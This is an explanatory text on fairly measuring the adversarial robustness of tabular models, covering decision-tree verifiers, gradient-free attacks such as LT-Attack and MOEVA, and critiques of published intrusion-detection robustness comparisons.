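Most neural networks for tables are small enough to run the long attack on all of them. TabPFN is an exception, because every gradient step has to process the whole context again. Scholten's comparison with linear models took almost 16 hours on five small synthetic datasets, even with only five steps and five restarts. A reliable early sign of collapse would save the most time on models like TabPFN.

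## How can tree ensembles and other models without useful gradients be compared fairly?

Running PGD for longer doesn't help against a decision tree, because the gradient is zero at every step. A decision tree puts each row through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is above 30,000, until the row reaches a leaf, which holds a prediction. A random forest averages many trees, and gradient boosting adds up many trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. In all three, changing a feature has no effect on the output until its value crosses a threshold, when the output jumps.

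Suppose a lender's tree has one split and approves applicants with incomes above 30,000. For an applicant with an income of 30,400, the slope of the output is zero, so FGSM computes $\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(0) = 0$ and returns the same row at any budget. But lowering the income by 400 changes the decision to a rejection. With the earlier standard deviation of 20,000, that is a change of 0.02 in z-scored units, a fifth of a budget of 0.1.

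If the tree classifies 900 of 1,000 applicants correctly and an attack could push 150 of those across the threshold, its robust accuracy is 75%. Its accuracy under FGSM would still be 90%, the same as without an attack. FGSM would leave any tree's accuracy unchanged, so this result doesn't show whether the tree is robust.

PGD with a random start does slightly better, but only by chance. At a budget of 0.1, it starts from a random income between 28,400 and 32,400, and 40% of that interval is below the threshold. The later steps do nothing, so PGD amounts to adding random noise. Noise works here because only one feature has to cross a threshold. If an error requires five features to cross their thresholds, each with a 10% chance, one start in 100,000 succeeds.

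A nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the most similar training rows, also has no useful gradient. The problem is harder to spot in an ensemble that averages a neural network with boosted trees, because the ensemble does have a gradient. That gradient comes entirely from the network, so PGD can't account for how the trees' predictions will change. Logistic regression has a useful gradient, and although some libraries don't return it, anyone can calculate it from the weights.

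### Measuring the distance to another leaf

Trees have an advantage that partly makes up for their missing gradients. Their thresholds are listed in the model, so a program can calculate which rows an attacker could move across them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, start from a single split. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, a row can cross a split on feature $j$ with threshold $\eta$ only if

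$$\eta - \epsilon \le x_j \le \eta + \epsilon.$$

Changes to other features don't matter for that split, and rows outside this band stay on their side whatever the attacker does.

Chen and colleagues give an example with ten points and two possible splits. The first split classifies 80% of the points correctly, but a permitted change can move any point across the threshold, so its worst-case accuracy is zero. The second classifies 70% correctly, and no permitted change can lower that. Ordinary training would choose the first split. Their training method instead scores each split by an approximation of its worst case.

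For a whole tree, each leaf corresponds to a box, the set of inputs that end up there. Suppose a tree approves applicants only if their income is above 30,000 and they are older than 25. It rejects a 24-year-old with an income of 28,000. To reach the approving leaf, the income has to rise by just over 2,000 and the age by just over a year. These changes are 0.1 and 0.077 standard deviations, so the $L_\infty$ distance is the larger of the two, 0.1, and the $L_2$ distance is 0.126. The smallest distance to any leaf with a different label is the exact size of the smallest perturbation that changes the row's prediction.

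This is quick for one tree but much harder for an ensemble. In a forest of 100 trees, each row lands in 100 leaves, one per tree, and the prediction depends on their combined values. A combination of leaves is possible only if all their boxes overlap. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees, and finding the smallest successful change is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case. Exact solvers exist, but they can take minutes or more per row.

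A verifier can avoid the full search by computing a lower bound on the total score instead of the exact minimum. Suppose three boosted trees give an applicant scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and a positive total means approval. Among the leaves the applicant can reach within the budget, the lowest scores are −0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. These add up to 0.1, so no permitted change can get the applicant rejected. If they added up to −0.1, the result would be inconclusive, because the three leaves might be incompatible. For example, one could require an income below 29,000 and another an income above 31,000.

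Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, tighten this bound by merging small groups of trees and ruling out incompatible leaves within each group. They compared the result with an exact solver and a black-box attack on boosted trees. The figures are average $L_\infty$ distances on features scaled from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Proved safe up to | Exact smallest change | Change found by the attack |
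|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.221 |
| Diabetes | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.064 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.0022 | 0.0028 | 0.015 |
| Webspam | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 0.027 |

On the breast-cancer data, the attack found changes almost as small as the exact solver's, but on Webspam its changes were about 35 times as large. The exact average on Webspam is 0.00076, so at most about 15% of the rows can need a change above 0.005. At least about 85% of the rows are therefore vulnerable at a budget of 0.005, even though the attack's average change is more than five times that budget.

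The verifier works for any box, so each feature can have its own budget, and a fixed field gets a budget of zero. It doesn't handle rules between columns, but its guarantees remain valid when such rules apply, because the rules only restrict the attacker. An $L_\infty$ guarantee also covers an $L_2$ budget with the same epsilon, because the $L_2$ ball is inside the box.

### Attacks that don't need the model's gradient

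The most direct way to apply FGSM or PGD to a tree ensemble is through a surrogate, a neural network trained on the same data or on the ensemble's predictions. The evaluator attacks the network and tests the resulting rows on the trees. This would work well for a lending model with one split on income, since almost any surrogate would learn that a lower income makes rejection more likely. It works less well when the trees have many narrow steps that the network smooths over. If the transferred rows don't fool the trees, that may be because the two models differ rather than because the trees are robust.

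*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), which is part of AutoAttack, queries the model and uses its scores. Its $L_\infty$ version starts by moving every pixel up or down by $\epsilon$. At each iteration it picks a random square of the image, chooses new directions for the pixels in it, and keeps the change only if the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other class falls. The squares get smaller as the attack goes on. For tabular data, the evaluator could replace the squares with random sets of columns.

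The attack's jumps of up to $2\epsilon$ help against trees because they can cross a threshold in one move. But the attack tries only $x_j - \epsilon$ and $x_j + \epsilon$ for each feature, apart from values clipped at the edge of their range. Suppose a tree rejects incomes between 30,500 and 31,500 and approves all others. With a budget of 2,000, an applicant with an income of 30,000 can reach the rejected band, but the attack would try only 28,000 and 32,000, both of which the tree approves. Such a band is unlikely in a sensible credit model, but an ensemble of hundreds of trees can contain many of them.

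HopSkipJump and other attacks that use only the predicted label usually start from a misclassified point and move along the decision boundary towards the original row, using many queries to estimate each direction. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, explain that these attacks often get stuck on trees because the boundary is made of flat faces and corners, and the path to a closer adversarial example may first lead away from the original row.

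Their own attack, LT-Attack, also starts from a misclassified point, but it uses the trees' structure to move. Each move switches one tree to a different leaf whose box overlaps the boxes of the other trees' current leaves. LT-Attack picks the move that lands closest to the original row while keeping the point misclassified, and it stops when no such move gets closer than the current point.

They tested it on two sets of boosted trees for the digit dataset MNIST, one with ordinary training and one trained for robustness. The distances are again $L_\infty$ averages, and the last column divides the second by the first:

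| Method | Ordinary trees | Robustly trained trees | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignOPT, labels only | 0.195 | 0.513 | 2.6 times |
| HopSkipJump, labels only | 0.117 | 0.389 | 3.3 times |
| Cube, random search with scores | 0.056 | 0.296 | 5.3 times |
| LT-Attack, full access | 0.029 | 0.290 | 10 times |
| Exact solver | 0.014 | 0.270 | 19 times |

The adversarial distance HopSkipJump found was more than eight times the exact minimum for the ordinary trees, but only 1.4 times for the robustly trained trees. Because the attack was much weaker against the ordinary trees, running it on both models was not enough for a fair comparison, and it hid most of the benefit of robust training. With other models, such a difference in attack strength could reverse a ranking.

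No single attack was the best substitute for an exact solver in every case. On the ordinary trees for the breast-cancer data, the exact average distance was 0.222. HopSkipJump found 0.256, and Cube found 0.530, about twice as large. If an exact solver is too slow, the evaluator should run several attacks and keep the smallest change found for each row.

The methods also differ in what they can prove about robust accuracy at a fixed budget:

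| Method | What it needs | Result for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a surrogate | Training data or queries to the model | Upper bound |
| Square Attack or Cube | Scores | Upper bound |
| HopSkipJump | Predicted labels | Upper bound |
| MOEVA | Class probabilities and the table's rules | Upper bound |
| LT-Attack | The trees themselves | Upper bound |
| Verifier | The trees themselves | Lower bound |
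| Exact solver | The trees themselves and enough time | Exact value |

### MOEVA, CAA and the botnet detectors

A model can have ordinary gradients and still be out of reach for gradient attacks, if the data has enough rules. CTU, the botnet dataset in TabularBench, has 360 rules between features. Simonetto and colleagues attacked their usual five neural networks on it, again with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5:

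| Model | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% |
| VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |

The gradient attacks CAPGD, CPGD and LowProFool did not cause a single row to be misclassified. An evaluator who used only these attacks would have judged TabNet as robust as the other four models, although MOEVA can disguise all the botnet traffic that TabNet recognises.

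An earlier experiment by the same group, on the same kind of data, helps explain the failure. Plain PGD fooled a neural network on every CTU row, but none of the altered rows satisfied all the rules. CPGD, which adds a penalty for each broken rule, fooled the network on 17.57% of rows, and none of its altered rows satisfied all the rules either. Simonetto and colleagues suspect that hundreds of penalties pull the gradient in conflicting directions.

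MOEVA is a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and alters a set of candidate solutions. It works as follows.

1. Make many copies of the original row, which already obeys the rules.
2. Create new rows by swapping blocks of features between pairs of existing ones.
3. Change some of the new values at random, leaving fixed fields alone and staying within each feature's range.
4. Measure each row's probability for the original class, its distance from the original row, and its total penalty for broken rules.
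5. Keep rows that no other row beats on these measures taken together, add others for variety until the set is full, and return to step 2.

Because MOEVA tracks the three measures separately, it can keep both a row that is nearly misclassified but breaks a rule and a row that satisfies the rules but is still classified correctly. A later swap may combine the useful parts of both.

The table gives results for 100 iterations, but longer searches broke more models. RLN's accuracy collapsed, as the previous section noted, and VIME's fell below 40% with 200 iterations and to zero with 1,000. TabTransformer and STG withstood the longer searches. They may be robust, or a different search may break them. Raising the perturbation budget made little difference, so on this dataset the length of the search mattered more than the size of epsilon. BF*, a graph search that also works without gradients,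 reduced TabNet's accuracy to 13.0% but left VIME's at 95.1%, so it would have missed one of the two weaknesses that MOEVA found.

TabularBench's CAA attack combines CAPGD and MOEVA, each of which finds examples that the other misses. Across the four datasets, CAPGD broke 477 of the original rows that MOEVA did not, and MOEVA broke another 953 that CAPGD did not. Running the faster CAPGD first also saves time when it succeeds. For RLN on the loan data, CAA took 10 seconds and MOEVA alone took 50. On CTU, CAPGD never succeeded and made CAA slightly slower than MOEVA alone.

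On trees, only CAA's second stage, MOEVA, would work, which affects comparisons with neural networks. The neural network VIME had 24.1% accuracy on the loan data under MOEVA and 2.4% under CAA. A hypothetical forest with 20% accuracy under MOEVA would look less robust than VIME if both faced only MOEVA, but much more robust if VIME faced CAA. CAA gives the better estimate of VIME's robustness, but the forest also needs an attack designed for trees before the two can be ranked.

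The 2021 experiments did include random forests, with the same MOEVA attack:

| Dataset | Success against neural network | Success against random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Loans (LCLD) | 97.48% | 41.51% |
| Botnet traffic (CTU-13) | 100% | 5.41% |

The forest and the network ranked unattacked rows equally well on each dataset, so poor ordinary performance doesn't explain the gap. Some of the gap may be real robustness. But MOEVA is guided by the model's probability, and a forest's probability changes only when a row moves to another leaf in at least one tree, so many of the search's small changes give it no information. An older attack designed for trees did even worse on the loan forest. Ignoring the rules, it fooled the forest on 11.86% of rows, while MOEVA fooled it on 61.84%. Running a verifier on these forests would show how much of the remaining accuracy is guaranteed.

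### Are random forests stable under FGSM and PGD?

Studies of network intrusion detection often report that random forests withstand FGSM and PGD better than neural networks. The perturbations have to come from another model, since the forest has no gradient.

Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi, in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of AI Intrusion Detection Systems Using Automated Traffic Generation*, trained four detectors on CICIDS2017, a dataset of network connections with 78 numerical features scaled from 0 to 1. They ran FGSM and PGD on a separate neural network and tested the altered connections on all four:

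| Detector | No attack | FGSM, 0.01 | FGSM, 0.05 | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.9% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Logistic regression | 96.1% | 83.1% | 61.5% | 82.2% | 70.0% |
| Neural network | 98.2% | 80.6% | 64.4% | 69.3% | 30.8% |
| Convolutional network | 94.1% | 78.5% | 62.5% | 80.2% | 79.9% |

The forest lost 19 percentage points of accuracy at the smallest budget, 0.01, which was the largest loss of the four models under FGSM at that budget. Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi conclude that the forest was consistently stable, but its accuracy was constant only after this initial drop.

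The forest's accuracy was 80.49% under both attacks at all three budgets tested, which is suspicious because about 80% of the connections in CICIDS2017 are harmless. A detector that labelled everything harmless would score about 80%, and stronger perturbations couldn't lower its accuracy any further. The forest may have stopped detecting malicious connections altogether at a budget of 0.01.

A second test supports the same conclusion. They applied the perturbations to traffic from another dataset, where about 72.6% of connections are harmless, and the forest's accuracy was 72.0% with or without the attack. Labelling everything harmless would score slightly higher, so the forest may have had almost no detections to lose. Reporting recall for harmful connections before and after each attack would show whether this was the case in both tests.

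The same study also ran HopSkipJump at a budget of 0.03 on 1,000 connections. The forest's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 81.7%, the largest drop of any model, while the neural network's fell from 97.9% to 92.1%. This contradicts the claim that the forest was stable under every attack. It doesn't prove that the forest is the weakest model, because it isn't clear from the description whether HopSkipJump ran on each detector or on the surrogate.

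The study's other black-box attack, ZOO, estimates gradients from the model's scores. At a budget of 0.03, it didn't change logistic regression's accuracy, while transferred FGSM examples with the same budget cut it to 74.4%. ZOO's search was evidently too short. It ran for ten iterations and changed four features in each, so it could have changed at most 40 of the 78 features.

Heydari and Nyarko, in *Evaluating Network Intrusion Detection Models for Enterprise Security*, compared a random forest with a neural network on another dataset, UNSW-NB15. They used 150 steps of PGD and budgets stated as a share of each feature's range:

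| Budget | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87% | 79% |
| 1% | 70% | 50% |
| 5% | 49% | 48% |
| 10% | 47% | 47% |

The paper concludes that the network is more vulnerable. This holds at 1%, where the network lost 29 points and the forest 17, but not at 10%, where the network lost 32 and the forest 40. The paper doesn't report which model supplied the gradients. If it was the neural network under test, the attack was designed for that network and only transferred to the forest, and this difference alone could explain the 20-point lead at 1%.

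Transferred attacks are more informative when they succeed than when they fail. At a budget of 5%, the transferred examples reduced the forest's accuracy to 49%, so its robust accuracy under those limits is at most 49%. At 1%, its accuracy was 70% on these particular perturbations, but others within the same budget might lower it further. The 70% figure may interest a company whose attackers have no access to its detector, but it doesn't measure the forest's worst-case robustness.

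The next step is to run LT-Attack on the forest itself, with the same limits on each feature. Zhang and colleagues found that its $L_2$ distances for ordinary random forests matched the exact ones, to the precision they report, on several datasets. The exact distances averaged 0.146 for the random forest and 0.073 for boosted trees on Diabetes, but 0.018 and 0.043 on MNIST, so it isn't safe to assume that forests are always robust.

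### Comparing a forest with a neural network

Both models need the same permitted region in the original units and the same treatment of invalid rows. In FraudBench, changing only the treatment of invalid rows changed the rankings. The scaler is easy to overlook with trees, because an ordinary tree makes the same decisions when its thresholds are rescaled with the data, but rescaling still changes which perturbations a given epsilon allows.

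The evaluator then runs three kinds of test:

1. **The strongest suitable attack for each model.** For the network this could be PGD with a margin loss and several restarts, followed by a gradient-free search. For the forest it could be LT-Attack or an exact solver, with a search such as MOEVA if there are rules between columns.
2. **One black-box attack on both models,** with the same number of queries. This shows what an attacker without access to either model could do.
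3. **An exchange of adversarial examples,** as in the comparison of TabPFN with linear models.

As before, only rows that survive every attack count as robust.

Queries are a better common limit than iterations because attacks differ in how many queries they use per iteration. HopSkipJump uses between 100 and 632, according to Zhang and colleagues, while Square Attack uses about one. Plotting robust accuracy against the number of queries also shows whether an attack was still finding adversarial examples for more rows when it stopped. For attacks that read the trees directly, running time is more informative than the number of queries.

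The evaluator can add a lower bound for the forest from a verifier. Suppose the verifier proves that 52% of test rows are robust and the best attack leaves 61% correct. The forest's true robust accuracy is then between 52% and 61%. If attacks reduce the neural network to 48%, the forest is more robust on these rows, and no stronger attack can change that. If they reduce the network only to 55%, either model could be more robust. If they leave it at 70%, the network looks better, but 70% is only an upper bound, so proving this would require a lower bound for the network above 61%.
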